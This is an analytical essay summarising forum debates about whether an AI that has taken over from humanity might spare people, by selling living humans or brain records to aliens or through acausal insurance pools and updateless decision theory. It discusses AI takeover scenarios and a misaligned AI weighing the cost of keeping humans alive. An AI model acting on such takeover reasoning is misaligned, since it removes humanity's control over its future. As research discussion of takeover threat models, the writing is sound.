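A misaligned neighbour would not necessarily rule out a sale either. It might buy human records to resell to somebody further away, or let messages through its territory for a fee. The AI from Earth would get a lower price and wait longer, but it could reach more than its 15 immediate neighbours.

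### Records or living people

The AI might keep living people or only scans of their brains. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated that keeping living people would take under a billionth of the AI's resources, and keeping scanned brains perhaps a trillionth. The AI could also keep people alive in a shelter while industry ruined the planet, which would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth's environment.

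Assuming 100 billion stars per galaxy, a trillionth of a territory of the size Hanson's team expects is between 10,000 and 3 million stars, and a billionth is between 10 million and 3 billion. If a buyer were equally happy with records, the AI would have no reason to keep anybody alive. A buyer who wanted living people would have to offer extra for them, enough to cover nearly the whole cost of keeping them alive, since records cost so little by comparison.

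Under Matolcsi's price list, an AI earns eight planets more for leaving people alone than for letting them survive only as software, which is far too little to cover what it would lose through delay. He separately promised to pay AIs more than they lose this way, and a buyer of living people would have to do the same.

The long wait also favours keeping records of people over keeping a population alive. If the first customer arrives in 200 million years or more, a living population would consist of our remote descendants, perhaps of a different species, unless the AI stops people from ageing. In about a billion years the brightening Sun will make the Earth too hot for life, so the AI might have to move them. A record would only need storage and occasional copying, and it would preserve the people who were alive at the takeover.

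However, a young AI may not yet know how to scan a brain. It would have to keep people alive until it learned how, or freeze them and hope to scan them later. The delay matters most at this stage, so an AI that expects only a modest price might freeze people, or save only the genomes and writings it already has.

Soares counts being scanned and stored as being killed. In the comments under his post *But why would the AI kill us?*, he granted that an AI might plausibly save human brain states and sell them to aliens. But the AI would still destroy people's bodies, and he sees no need to mention a possible revival each time he warns that AI will kill everyone. He pointed out that most people believe in some kind of afterlife, yet they don't bring it up when they warn their friends about lethal dangers. Similarly, he told Greenblatt that people recommend seat belts without adding that car crash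 victims might wake up somewhere else.

One reader thought the difference mattered a great deal because most people care more about whether their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling them that everyone will certainly die could therefore mislead them about what they care about. The reader compared this to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target would soon kill every human. Soares agreed that "humanity will die" would be the wrong description if people lived on, confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he considers that outcome unlikely.

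Under Greenblatt's definition, scanning people without their consent counts as death if they would object on reflection, including because they strongly dislike what happens to them afterwards. It doesn't count as death if they consented or would be content with it on reflection. By this standard, nobody could say at the time of the scan whether a person had died, because that might depend on who bought the record a billion years later. The buyer might alter the mind before running it, run several copies, or never run it.

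Matolcsi wants the AI to leave people physically alive. He would pay for the rescue because of the conservative, common-sense part of his morality. He doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed, and running copies of them wouldn't satisfy that concern. Greenblatt also thinks ordinary morality is about what happens to people in the real world, and that an AI that spared them for a reward would literally have saved lives. If most buyers agreed, they would pay a high price for living people. But these are human intuitions about bodies and death, and aliens who had existed as software for a million years might not share them.

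### What aliens would want humans for

How the buyers treat the humans depends on why they wanted them. Some might buy out of reciprocity, perhaps as members of a pool of civilizations that insure one another. They would work out what humanity would have become if it had kept control of its AI, and pay for its rescue only if that humanity would have done as much for them. These buyers would have reason to find out what humans want and provide it, since they would hope for the same in our place. But they might decide that humanity would never have paid, and leave it with the AI.

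Soares doubts that many aliens would pay out of obligation, because humans who imagine the reverse case seem to be moved by kindness towards strangers. People who say they would rescue aliens from a misaligned AI, give them nice things and teach them about friendship don't usually require the aliens to prove first that they would have done the same. Soares had implied that the share of aliens who would pay out of obligation is vanishingly small, but he later conceded that it is not.

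Kind buyers would not apply this test, and even very weak kindness could be enough to pay for records. Christiano remarks under *But why would the AI kill us?* that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Human societies spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and he thinks they would also spend far more than that on helping aliens, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods hardly anyone believes in. If aliens have a roughly similar range of minor concerns, some should be willing to pay something for a species about to disappear.

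But humans might not like the result, even if the aliens are kind. Soares notes that people who decided to preserve nature might still change it deeply, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. He was describing an AI that cares slightly about humans, but the comparison fits a kind alien just as well. The alien might keep a version of humanity without the parts it found distressing. Or it might give every person complete freedom and a large budget of wishes, which Soares expects many humans would not survive.

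The reader of Greenblatt's notes who doubted that an AI would have even a weak motive to spare humans gave a 5 to 10% chance that trade with aliens, including distant ones, would provide one. The reader mainly doubted that aliens would have the kind of kindness required. Aliens who just want more happy beings to exist can create a trillion of them with the resources they would have paid the AI. They would buy humans only if they minded losing these particular beings in a way that no number of others could make up for. Many humans feel this way about their own species, and some feel it about whales, but nobody knows whether aliens would feel it about humans.

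Other buyers might want humans for a zoo, for research into how civilizations fail, or for some ritual that makes sense only to them. Soares expects many more buyers of this sort than friendly ones. He thinks anyone who insists on expecting something other than oblivion after a takeover should expect it to be "some weird shit". A collector might keep people comfortable in a convincing copy of the twenty-first century, while a researcher might simulate the same person's last week ten thousand times. Greenblatt mentions a worse possibility, in which somebody wants humans in order to threaten them, because another civilization cares about humans and might pay to stop the abuse. He thinks it unlikely that anyone would bother, but the outcome could be worse than death.

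Living people can go to only one buyer at a time, so a kind civilization could protect them by outbidding the rest. Greenblatt points out that records are different, because the AI can copy them freely and sell them to everyone. He regards this as mostly good news, since friendly buyers wouldn't have to outbid anybody, and he estimates that running the copies decently would take far less than 10^-25 of the universe's resources. But the researcher and the blackmailer could each buy a copy too. To prevent this, a kind buyer would have to pay the AI to destroy its own records and sell no others. The buyer would have no easy way to check that the AI had done so, especially if it had already been trading with its other neighbours for a hundred million years.

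## Distant aliens as a mutual insurance pool

An AI can sell humans to alien neighbours only if it eventually meets them. Most alien civilizations, if any exist, are probably too far away to meet and could influence the AI only through acausal trade. Greenblatt thinks they could still take the place of our own surviving quantum branches. In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he suggested that civilizations which evolved independently could form an insurance pool, in which the members that keep control of their AI pay to save the members that lose it. The pool needs no contract or advance premium. Before a civilization knows how its own AI will turn out, it adopts a policy of paying if it succeeds and hopes that others in the same position do the same.

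Matolcsi partly accepted this framing. After reading the comments, he wrote that he would now put more emphasis on the plan as an insurance contract between young civilizations, though he still thought most people would do better to think about the simulations. His version also insures against living in a relatively small universe. Young civilizations don't know how large their universe is compared with others, and the successful ones that turn out to live in a large one would cover everybody else.

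The pool doesn't depend on many-worlds, because a species on another planet is real even if every quantum event has a single outcome. It might also work if our failure is quantum-robust, meaning that nearly all recent branches of our history fail, because aliens were never part of that history.

Greenblatt assumed, conservatively in his view, that evolved life keeps control of 1% of all resources by weight and would spend a millionth of that share on saving strangers from their AIs. On these assumptions, the pool could offer one part in 100 million of all resources. Misaligned AIs hold nearly all the rest, so the offer is also about one part in 100 million of what they own.

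That offer just covers Matolcsi's upper estimate of the resources an AI would give up by sparing humanity. It is ten times what the AI would need if sparing humanity took one billionth of its resources, and 10,000 times what it would need if that took one trillionth. But in the same discussion, Greenblatt put the compensation needed at up to one part in 10 million, which is ten times the offer. If evolved life kept only 0.1% of resources, it could still make the same offer by giving up one part in 100,000 of what it had.

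### Three planets

Greenblatt explained the pool with an example. Three planets have evolved life, they count equally, and nothing else exists. The aliens on each planet think they have a 50% chance of losing control to an AI, and these chances are independent. They badly want not to die, and would give up to a thousandth of their future resources to avoid it. They all know that the other two planets exist and are in the same situation. (Greenblatt put the planets in one universe, where the winners could eventually trade with each other directly, but the arithmetic is the same if they never meet.)

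Without a deal, each species has a 50% chance of survival, which is its chance of keeping control. A deal raises this to 87.5%, because all three species survive unless all three lose control, which happens one time in eight. The additional 37.5 percentage points are the chance that a species loses control and is rescued.

The deal takes very little of the aliens' resources. In the worst case where it still works, one survivor has to compensate the AIs on two lost planets. If an AI gives up one part in 100 million of its resources to spare a species, the survivor must give up two parts in 100 million, and these aliens were willing to give up 50,000 times as much. Greenblatt concluded that all of them would want the deal.

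Now suppose that whatever makes one of the three planets lose control of its AI makes all three lose control. Half the time all three keep control and nobody needs rescuing, and the rest of the time nobody is left who can pay for a rescue. Each species therefore has a 50% chance of survival, the same as without insurance. House insurers have this problem with floods. A company can easily replace one house in a thousand each year, but if all thousand stand in the same valley, one flood can destroy more houses than it can replace.

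### When alignment is hard for everyone

The real situation is probably between these extremes. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy for every species or hard for every species, and that 99% of species succeed if it is easy and 1% if it is hard. Each species still has a 50% chance overall, but a pool of three has only a 51.5% chance of containing a survivor, and a 3% chance if alignment is hard.

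The table shows what happens as the pool grows. A species on its own has a 50% chance of succeeding in every column. In the last column, the hard case is much harder, with one species in a billion succeeding, and the easy case is correspondingly easier.

| Members | Chance of a survivor if fates are independent | If 1% succeed in the hard case | If one in a billion succeed in the hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
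| 3 | 87.5% | 51.5% | 50% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 82% | 50% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 50.0005% |
| 10 billion | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 100% |

In the last column, 10,000 members are hardly better than one. Ten billion members would almost guarantee a survivor, but only about ten would survive, each with a billion lost planets to pay for. They couldn't afford this at Matolcsi's upper estimate of the cost. Adding members makes it more likely that somebody survives, but it doesn't reduce the average cost per survivor.

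So a pool can work even if 99% of species fail to solve the problem, because each survivor then has only 99 lost planets to cover. If only one species in a billion succeeds, the pool won't work unless sparing a planet takes very few resources.

### What species share and what they don't

James Faville, another commenter, divided the causes of success into physical facts about a civilization's history and logical facts about what sort of AI a civilization with a given history is likely to build. Faville argued that neither kind predicts the outcome without the other. Only the logical facts have to be the same for everyone.

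Alien civilizations could have very different histories. Aliens who live for a thousand years would expect to suffer the consequences of their own haste. Another species might have had a single government for centuries before it invented computers, or might have learned to be careful after nearly destroying itself with an earlier technology. Humans got from the first electronic computers to today's AI in about eighty years, but a species with worse materials or less interest in machines might take eight thousand.

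Such a species would lose little by waiting. At Ord's rate, a thousand-year delay puts about one part in five million of the reachable universe out of reach, and a million-year delay about one part in 5,000. With competitors 100 million light-years away on all sides, a million-year delay might lose it 3% of its territory. A patient species would therefore end up with nearly as many resources as a hasty one's AI. This matters because Greenblatt counts resources, not species, and he noted that his argument assumes no strong link between how much a civilization's universe counts and how likely that civilization is to lose control.

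A problem's difficulty also depends on who is trying to solve it. If a problem needs a thousand years of careful work, every species that allows itself ten years will fail, but one that allows itself ten thousand may solve it routinely. Suppose, for illustration, that one species in ten gives itself at least ten times as long as the typical species, one in a hundred at least a hundred times as long, and so on. Then if alignment takes a thousand times as long as the typical species allows, one species in a thousand succeeds, and if it takes a million times as long, one in a million does.

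By Soares's rule of thumb, luck among the recent branches of a single history could hardly produce even one page of missing knowledge. Because species differ, some could be patient enough to take the time to write it. But nobody knows how patience is distributed among aliens, and the share of survivors could fall much faster than in the illustration.

There are also reasons to expect species to be alike. Any species that builds computers must be able to cooperate in large groups, share knowledge and experiment with things it doesn't yet understand. Competition may speed this up, and it also makes people build AI before they are ready. If the most patient species tend never to develop advanced technology, the ones that reach our stage will be more like us than the average intelligent species is.

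Distant civilizations may also think alike. A reader of *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, a forum post about why we see no aliens, compared the situation to an exam that asks only which fruit the examiner is thinking of. You know that an equally clever student has already taken it and failed. That student probably said "apple", so you have a better chance with another fruit. Similarly, if civilizations independently choose the alignment plan that looks most sensible, and it has a flaw none of them can see, they will all fail.

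Insurance gives civilizations a reason to try different plans. Suppose exactly one of two plans, A and B, works, and everyone thinks A is 60% likely to be the right one. If every civilization follows A, there is a 40% chance that they all fail. If each instead chooses at random, with a 1% chance of picking B, the average share that keeps control falls only from 60% to 59.8%, but in a large pool some will always keep control. If A fails, the 1% who chose B can save the other 99% with about a millionth of their resources, even by Matolcsi's upper estimate. They don't need to communicate to arrange this. But one of the available plans has to work, and people have to accept slightly worse odds of keeping control at home in exchange for the chance of rescue from far away.

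### The worst tenth of cases

Soares thinks the fates of the pool's members may be very highly correlated. In many of the cases where he expects humanity to die, a civilization like the fictional dath ilan could have solved alignment, while ours was nowhere near. He thinks that pooling with aliens who look about as doomed as we do would then help little more than pooling with every human branch from the past 12,000 years. He expects the civilizations that want such insurance to be in roughly as much trouble as ours. They would add vastly more lost civilizations than saved ones to the pool, so the premiums would be very high.

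Greenblatt replied by asking Soares to imagine all the civilizations that seem to Soares about as competent as humanity. He took Soares to think that each has something like an 85% chance of losing control. Greenblatt argued that even if their fates are highly correlated, it would be very surprising if more than 99.9% of them failed. He thought that over 0.1% should survive even in the worst tenth of the cases in which our own world is lost, when the facts about alignment are quite bad, and that this would easily be enough to save the others.

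The budget condition supports this last step. If 0.1% of worlds survive, each survivor must pay for 999 lost worlds, at 999 times the cost of sparing one. When Soares restated the argument, he supposed that the AI might want a thousand times its cost to make up for distance, transaction fees and competing offers. The table shows the share of its resources each survivor would have to spend, with and without this markup.

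| Cost of sparing | Payment at cost | Payment with a thousandfold markup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |

A budget of one part in a million is enough in the last two rows without the markup, but only in the last row with it. The aliens in the three-planet example, who would pay up to a thousandth of their resources, could also cover the middle row with the markup, but not the highest cost. So a pool with a thousand lost members for each survivor can still work, but only if the cost of sparing is low enough or the survivors are generous enough.

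The weak point is the 0.1% figure, which Greenblatt offered as something Soares ought to believe. It doesn't follow from an 85% chance of takeover. Someone could reach 85% by thinking it 15% likely that nearly all such civilizations keep control and 85% likely that practically none do. There would then be hardly any survivors in the cases where help is needed. Greenblatt's own view is much more optimistic. He puts the chance of a takeover here at 35% and guesses that even in the worst tenth of cases, 30% of comparable civilizations would keep control, so each survivor would have just over two others to save. He said he hadn't thought about this very carefully.

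The two also have different pools in mind. Soares didn't object to assuming that 1% of evolved life in general succeeds, but he is pessimistic about civilizations like ours. Whether a pool can pay depends almost entirely on whether more careful species join it. Suppose that 1% of species are careful and nearly always succeed, while the other 99% resemble humans and succeed one time in a billion. If every species joins, about 1% of the pool survives, which is enough to pay, but without the careful species only one in a billion survives, which is too few.

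Greenblatt answers that no civilization knows in advance which group it belongs to, so all of them should want the widest and most varied pool available. A civilization that expects to do badly can still be a useful member if it agrees to contribute more should it succeed. Soares replies that careful civilizations could work out that they are careful and would then not need insurance. They disagree about why survivors would honour such a deal, and Greenblatt could be wrong about this even if he is right that survivors are common.

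In a separate exchange under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt told Habryka that more competent aliens might save some humans even if every species similar to ours fails at alignment, though he said this was even worse to depend on than rescue by our own kind. Habryka disagreed that such aliens would rescue us, but said he hadn't thought very hard about it.

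### How large the universe has to be

An insurance pool needs only enough civilizations for some of them to succeed at alignment, whereas duplicate Earths require a universe large enough for the same history to happen twice by chance. The expected number of successes is the number of civilizations, *N*, multiplied by the share that succeed, *s*. If the civilizations' outcomes are independent for a given difficulty of alignment, the chance that none succeeds is about e^(−*Ns*), which is less than 1% when *Ns* is five.

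Suppose 0.1% of civilizations succeed, so about 5,000 are needed. Estimates of how common aliens are differ by many orders of magnitude, but suppose each region the size of the observable universe contains one civilization on average. Space would then have to contain 5,000 such regions, making it about 17 times as wide as the part we can see. A closed universe with too little curvature to measure reliably could contain 2.5 million of these regions, and therefore about 2,500 surviving civilizations, although no planet in it would repeat human history.

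Even if civilizations were far rarer than this, with only one in every 10^100 regions, a sphere with a radius of about 10^61 metres would be expected to contain five survivors. By Tegmark's deliberately cautious method, the nearest atom-by-atom copy of the Earth would be about 10^(10^52) metres away, a number with about 10^52 digits, compared with 62 digits for the sphere's radius.

In a small universe, there might be no survivors. The 2011 analysis of curvature found that a closed universe would contain at least about 251 observable regions. With one civilization in each and a success rate of 0.1%, the chance of even one survivor is 22%. The trade could still work, because a lone survivor would have only 250 lost worlds to pay for instead of 999. It could offer the AI on each one about four times as much, which roughly makes up for the 78% chance that there is no survivor. An AI that wants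 as many paperclips as possible on average, and can't find out whether anyone survived, should be about as willing to accept as it would be in a much larger universe. It would then spare its makers even if there was no survivor to pay it, but it would have no such reason to spare them if it could work out that nobody had survived.

A larger universe can't make up for a very low success rate, because it doesn't reduce the share of resources each survivor must give up. If survivors give up a millionth of their resources and an AI gives up a trillionth of its own by sparing humanity, at least one civilization in a million must succeed for the trade to work. At that rate, five million civilizations would almost certainly include a survivor. If many more than five million civilizations existed and none survived, the success rate would almost certainly be too low for the trade to work in a universe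 of any size.

### If no evolved species ever succeeds

Perhaps no species can control an AI much more intelligent than itself, or only minds of a kind that evolution never produces can do so. If every species able to build such an AI does build one, *p* is zero and nobody can contribute to the pool. An infinite universe would then contain infinitely many species that lost control to their AIs and none that could save them, and other inflationary pockets would only add more lost species. The AIs could still trade with one another, but none would have a reason to offer anything for the survival of another AI's makers, unless a few happened to care about them.

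Even if alignment is impossible, some species could still become payers. A species that understood the danger and never built a superintelligent AI would keep control of its future. It could spread through space with simpler machines and become rich, though more slowly, and it might lose territory to any AI that got there first. It might also find it hard to predict what a distant superintelligence would do in return for payment, but it would have billions of years to study the question. There would be no payers only if every species that avoided building the AI also died out, stayed near its home planet or lost its territory to somebody else's AI.

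Soares is willing to assume that 1% of evolved life succeeds, which suggests that even he doesn't expect every civilization to fail. If they all do, no real civilization can pay for humanity's survival. The only candidates left are civilizations that would have existed if the mathematics had turned out differently.

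## Why a surviving civilization would pay, and whether its partners must exist

A civilization that still controls its AI has already survived the disaster it wanted insurance against. Giving up some of its galaxies to save strangers would make it no safer, but the insurance pool works only if survivors do it anyway. If no civilization anywhere keeps control of its AI, the only possible trading partners are ones that might have existed but don't, and a misaligned AI would have to spare humans in exchange for paperclips that nobody ever makes.

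### Paying out of concern

The simplest reason to pay is concern for the people who would otherwise die. Survivors who care whether humans die on a duplicate Earth can spend resources to save them, just as they would spend resources on anything else they wanted. In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt pointed out that people who care as much about other universes as about their own don't need to promise anything in advance, because they will still want to spend the resources when the time comes.

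Soares expected survivors to find better uses for their galaxies. He guessed that one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones, just as two people have more fun in the same room than in separate rooms. Giving up planets at home to save one elsewhere would then be a loss even if the trade used up nothing else. Matolcsi answered that survivors don't all have to agree. A few of them can make the trade with their own shares, unless everybody holds the same view or people are forbidden to act on any other.

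A surviving civilization may also have simpler ways to help. Habryka wasn't sure that he would rather pay an AI to spare an Earth elsewhere than recreate the Earth as a reserve in his own universe, which seemed much easier. Soares similarly asked why a rich civilization wouldn't bring some dead civilization back to life itself instead of paying an AI to spare one. A recreated Earth does nothing for someone who wants the original people not to be killed, but that wish is hard to defend. One commenter told Matolcsi that if he wanted some Earth to continue, Earth would continue anyway wherever alignment succeeded, and if he wanted many Earths, he should simply make more. Matolcsi thought this was probably right. He still wanted to pay, because he gave the common-sense part of his morality far more than one hundred-millionth of the weight in his decisions.

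### Promises that nobody can enforce

Matolcsi worried that his concern would fade. He was afraid that AI would kill everyone he knew, but if humanity succeeded, his friends would be safe, a million years might pass, and giving ten planets for one might look like a mistake. So he wanted to commit while he still felt the danger. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research advised him to commit only to thinking the argument over carefully afterwards, because acausal trade could be dangerous and strong promises might increase the danger.

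Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, objected that nobody can make such a commitment, since nothing people do today would bind them in the distant future. Dai compared Matolcsi to a child who yells at his future self to spend all his money on comic books and action figures, and whom the adult will ignore. Matolcsi replied that a child who solemnly promised one hundred-millionth of his adult fortune would probably get his action figures, and that the trade requires no more than that. Dai wasn't convinced, answering that adults today might honour such a promise because they are unsure whether they owe their former selves something, but that future people probably won't be unsure. They may also value their last planet as much as their first, so one part in 100 million would matter more to them than it does to a rich person now.

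Another commenter pointed out that the AI won't know whether humans would keep their word either, so it might put the chance at 50% and still accept. This doubt means humans must offer more, but it doesn't rule out the trade. If payers hold half the weight and offer ten planets for one, a paperclip maximizer gains as long as it thinks they are more than 10% likely to pay.

By the end of the discussion, Matolcsi had made a more cautious promise. If humanity wins and he is alive to see it, he will remember how frightening the present was, argue for the scheme, and spend a significant part of his own resources on it if necessary, unless a currently unknown reason against it emerges. This gives an AI some evidence of what people like him want. But if Dai is right, survivors will pay only if they see a reason to do so at the time, when they already know they are safe.

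### Paying after the coin has landed

Updateless decision theory provides such a reason. Its standard illustration is a thought experiment from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what anyone would do, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 after tails. You will never meet Omega again, and you knew nothing about the game until the coin had landed.

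Before the toss, a person who would pay had an even chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $100, an average gain of $4,950, while a person who would refuse could expect to gain nothing. Now that the coin has landed, handing over the money seems pointless, and Nesov asks whether someone who still pays is winning.

Decision theories differ on whether to pay. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that causal decision theory, which considers only an action's effects, recommends refusing. Evidential decision theory, which considers whatever an action is evidence for, also recommends refusing, because the player already knows how the coin fell. Updateless decision theory recommends paying, because paying was part of the policy that looked best before the toss.

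A commenter offered a more everyday version, in which a lottery has two tickets left at $100 each, and one will win $10,000. You are away, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, but it loses. Most people would probably pay Bob back, though another commenter noted that Bob is a friend whose goodwill you will need again, which isn't true of Omega.

Paying doesn't depend on having promised to. Soares explained this with another standard puzzle, Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him from a cash machine when you get there. Soares would pay even though he hasn't bound himself to, because when he imagines being someone who doesn't pay, he imagines dying in the desert.

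A surviving civilization is in much the same position as the player. The coin is whatever decided that it kept control of its AI. The civilization now has to give up a small sum, but if it had lost control, others would have saved it, provided they predicted it would pay.

In a postscript, Nesov asks the reader to assume that the coin falls the same way in nearly all branches of many-worlds. The player then receives the $10,000 in almost no branches, just as humanity survives in almost none if its failure is quantum-robust. An updateless player still pays, because paying was the best policy given what anyone knew before the toss.

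### A digit of pi in place of a coin

The difficulty of alignment is partly a mathematical fact, so a coin toss is an imperfect comparison. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, posted in September 2009, Nesov replaced the toss with the 10,000th digit of pi. Omega asks for $100 because the digit is even, and says it would have paid $10,000 if the digit had been odd.

This version has a loophole. Suppose the digit is odd and Omega decides whether to pay by simulating a player who has been told that it is even. The simulated player can calculate that the digit is odd, conclude that it must be inside a prediction, and hand over $100 that isn't real. If the digit really is even, the player can calculate that too and refuse to pay. The player therefore gets Omega's payment when the digit is odd and loses nothing when it is even.

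Soares concluded that a sensible predictor would reward only people whose decision doesn't depend on the digit. They may calculate it, as long as they don't act on the answer. The player then has to compare Omega's offer with the value of using the information. For a remote digit of pi, the offer may well be worth accepting. But if the player's basic ability to reason depends on the fact, Soares thinks the player should refuse.

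Another difficulty arises when a mind builds one smarter than itself. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) considers an AI to which the digit is as obvious as 1 = 1. Such an AI seems right to refuse to pay, but its makers, who couldn't calculate the digit, would have wanted to build an AI that pays. The notes tentatively suggest that the AI should act on a "logical prior" inherited from its makers, meaning the probabilities they gave to mathematical claims they couldn't check. It would then pay Omega, but for an ordinary bet on the digit, it would do the calculation and use the answer.

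A successful civilization could build this into its own AI. A misaligned AI is also more capable than its makers, but they failed to give it the goals they intended, so they have little reason to expect that it shares their view of mathematics. The rule also has a strange consequence: an AI that follows it must keep making sacrifices for the sake of logically impossible worlds, like one where 2 + 2 = 5, even after it has worked out that its makers could never have aligned it.

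### Whether anyone insures a smoker

Greenblatt used this reasoning to explain why competent civilizations would pay to rescue incompetent ones. Soares objected that the competent species in Greenblatt's three-planet example could think a little longer and discover that they are competent. Similarly, people don't share an insurance pool against cancer with a lifelong smoker who already has a large throat tumour, though they may give to his fundraiser out of charity. The smoker could argue that everyone would have wanted to join a pool before they knew who had tumours. The others would answer that they don't smoke, so they never faced the same risk.

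Greenblatt replied that you might want to join the pool at the age of ten, before you have started smoking. He imagined planets that could each find out, by thinking for a while, whether their chance of losing control was 99.99999% or 0.0000001%. None has done so yet, so each puts its chance at 50%, and all would prefer to make the deal before thinking further. This is the same problem as the mugging with a digit of pi, because anyone can work out the answer, but the deal is worth having only if nobody acts on that answer.

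He also imagined a world where everyone had a one-in-ten chance of growing up to own a galaxy. Ten-year-olds could agree to give up a millionth of that galaxy if they got it, in exchange for excellent health care if they didn't, and many people would accept. Greenblatt blamed the lack of such schemes on irrationality, the law and adverse selection, which is the tendency of people who expect to need insurance to be the most eager to buy it. Soares's complaint was similar to this last problem.

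Soares partly agrees. He thinks there probably are competent civilizations that will look for the points where their own history could have gone wrong and pay whoever could save them there. They would pay even without having promised to, because when they imagine the alternatives, nothing marks any one of them as the real one. But he expects them to spend this money on worlds close to their own, or on other threats they can identify precisely, before helping strangers.

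Soares summed up the strangers' offer as a contract in which a civilization gives up a millionth of its resources, and in return others will pay any AI that takes it over. The contract is valid only if the civilization signs for reasons that don't depend on its competence and that take no particular skill to reach. Soares compared this to an offer that becomes void if you read the small print. Someone who makes such an offer is probably trying to cheat you, and he thinks that suspicion is largely justified here, because civilizations like ours would be trying to talk their way into a pool of safer civilizations.

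Greenblatt answered that nobody has to be tricked. If Soares thinks humanity has a 15% chance of keeping control, then humanity has a 15% chance of being one of the civilizations that pay, so it would bring the pool a real contribution as well as a large risk.

James Faville argued instead that because humans can't yet predict or rescue aliens, the AI that a successful civilization builds later must make the deal. Soares had treated a civilization's competence as inseparable from its ability to reason. Faville thought this was probably true of the civilization itself, but saw no reason for it to be true of its AI, which would reason well even if its makers had succeeded by luck. Such an AI could set aside the question of competence as easily as a person can ignore a digit of pi. It would take into account everything that physically happened in its partner's history up to some late date, but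 leave out some of the mathematical facts that determine whether a civilization with that history solves alignment.

These replies show that the deal is possible, but not when a civilization should imagine making it. A species that has always been careful was never at risk of becoming reckless, unlike a ten-year-old who might take up smoking. It could ask which policy would have looked best before it had computers, before it built its first cities, or before it knew what kind of species it was. Only the last of these starting points gives it a reason to insure species as reckless as ours, and updateless decision theory doesn't specify which one is right.

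The careful species would save little by excluding the hasty ones, however. Suppose careful and hasty species are equally common, and that 99% of the careful ones succeed but only 1% of the hasty ones do. If they all join one pool, each survivor has one lost world to pay for. That takes one part in 100 million of its resources, even at Matolcsi's upper estimate of what an AI loses by sparing its makers. Excluding the hasty species would save the careful ones nearly all of that, but slight kindness would be enough to make them forgo the saving. If only one species in a thousand is careful, each survivor has about 90 lost worlds to pay for. The payment rises to about one part in a million of its resources, and the reason for paying begins to matter more.

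### One universe with nobody else in it

So far, the trading partners have been real civilizations. Now suppose that many-worlds is false, space is finite, and Earth has the only civilization there will ever be. If a misaligned AI takes over, no other civilization exists to make paperclips for it in return for sparing humanity.

Greenblatt told Matolcsi that the argument for the trade should still hold without simulations or a multiverse, as long as the AI is roughly updateless and has a reasonable prior (the probabilities it assigned before seeing any evidence). Matolcsi deferred to him on this.

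The AI is then the player in the counterfactual mugging. In the counterfactual world, humanity kept control and made paperclips because it predicted that the AI would have spared it. In the real world, the AI has to leave humans alive and gets nothing in return. An AI that follows this policy can still expect more paperclips than one that doesn't, if the expectation is calculated before anyone knows which world is real. Humanity would have faced the same problem in the world where it won. It would have had to make paperclips to honour a bargain with an AI that never took over, even though its people never needed saving.

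The budget condition stays the same, but *p* is now the prior probability that humanity would succeed. This makes an enormous difference if the outcome is quantum-robust, because, as Faville pointed out, the share of surviving branches doesn't matter to an updateless AI. If the prior gives humanity a 15% chance, the payers must offer a little under six times what the AI loses, which is about one part in 18 million of their resources at Matolcsi's upper estimate. Unlike branches and duplicate Earths, worlds that might have existed can supply payers even when the doubt is about mathematics.

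Faville considers it normal to trade with partners who turn out not to exist. Someone who wants insurance has reason to avoid such trades, because insurance has to protect them in the world that turns out to be real. But an AI that wants more resources on average should accept a good enough offer from anyone who might exist. Considering such partners gives it more offers to choose from, and many may be generous, since humans would give up a lot to make their survival more certain. The AI also runs a greater risk of making its sacrifice for nothing, so an offer has to be large enough to make up for that risk.

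Whether the trade works depends heavily on what counts as a reasonable prior. If the AI starts out already knowing how hard alignment is, it gives no weight to the world in which humanity won, so that world has nothing to offer it. If it starts from complete ignorance, it has to consider every being that might have existed, including those that would have paid it to kill humans.

A commenter called Caspian made a similar objection to Nesov's puzzle by inventing No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose you will meet either Omega or No-mega, but don't yet know which. With the amounts in Nesov's puzzle, paying Omega is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33%. People who face Omega can reply that Omega is the one they have met. An AI deciding whether to spare humanity for the sake of unreal payers can't give that reply, because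 it will never meet any of them. It can still favour the payers whose wishes it has evidence for, such as the humans who lived on its planet, some of whom wrote down what they would have paid for.

Soares expected arguments of this kind to end badly, with aliens who don't exist offering the AI resources in their realm if it gives humans a pleasant epilogue in this one. Once such partners can bid, he said, there are far more bidders to outbid, and any one of them would find it even harder to direct payment to the particular AI that took over.

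### Caring only about the real world

An AI can also reject the whole idea because it considers unreal paperclips worthless. In a conversation with Dai, one commenter took this view about human choices. He said he cares only about the real world. People usually defend acting otherwise, he said, by appealing to consistency over time, the rule that a rational person should do now whatever their earlier self would have wanted. He saw no independent reason to accept that rule.

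Dai found this position puzzling. If only one world is real and you care about nothing else, your later self knows more than your earlier self about which world that is, so Dai thought it odd that the earlier self would want to overrule the later one. The commenter didn't, and gave the example of a hitchhiker in the desert who wants to be someone who will pay for a ride, but who would rather keep the money once at the cash machine. The hitchhiker cares about the same things in both places but has different incentives because the situation has changed.

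A symmetric version of the mugging is harder for him to dismiss. Omega asks for $100 however the coin falls, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it fallen the other way. People who care about what happens in the unreal case pay, and end up $9,900 richer every time. People who don't care about it refuse and get nothing, because paying after one result affects only the reward they would have received after the other. So concern for unreal worlds can make someone better off in the real one. But this doesn't carry over to an AI that has won and is alone in the universe, because no Omega is left to pay it.

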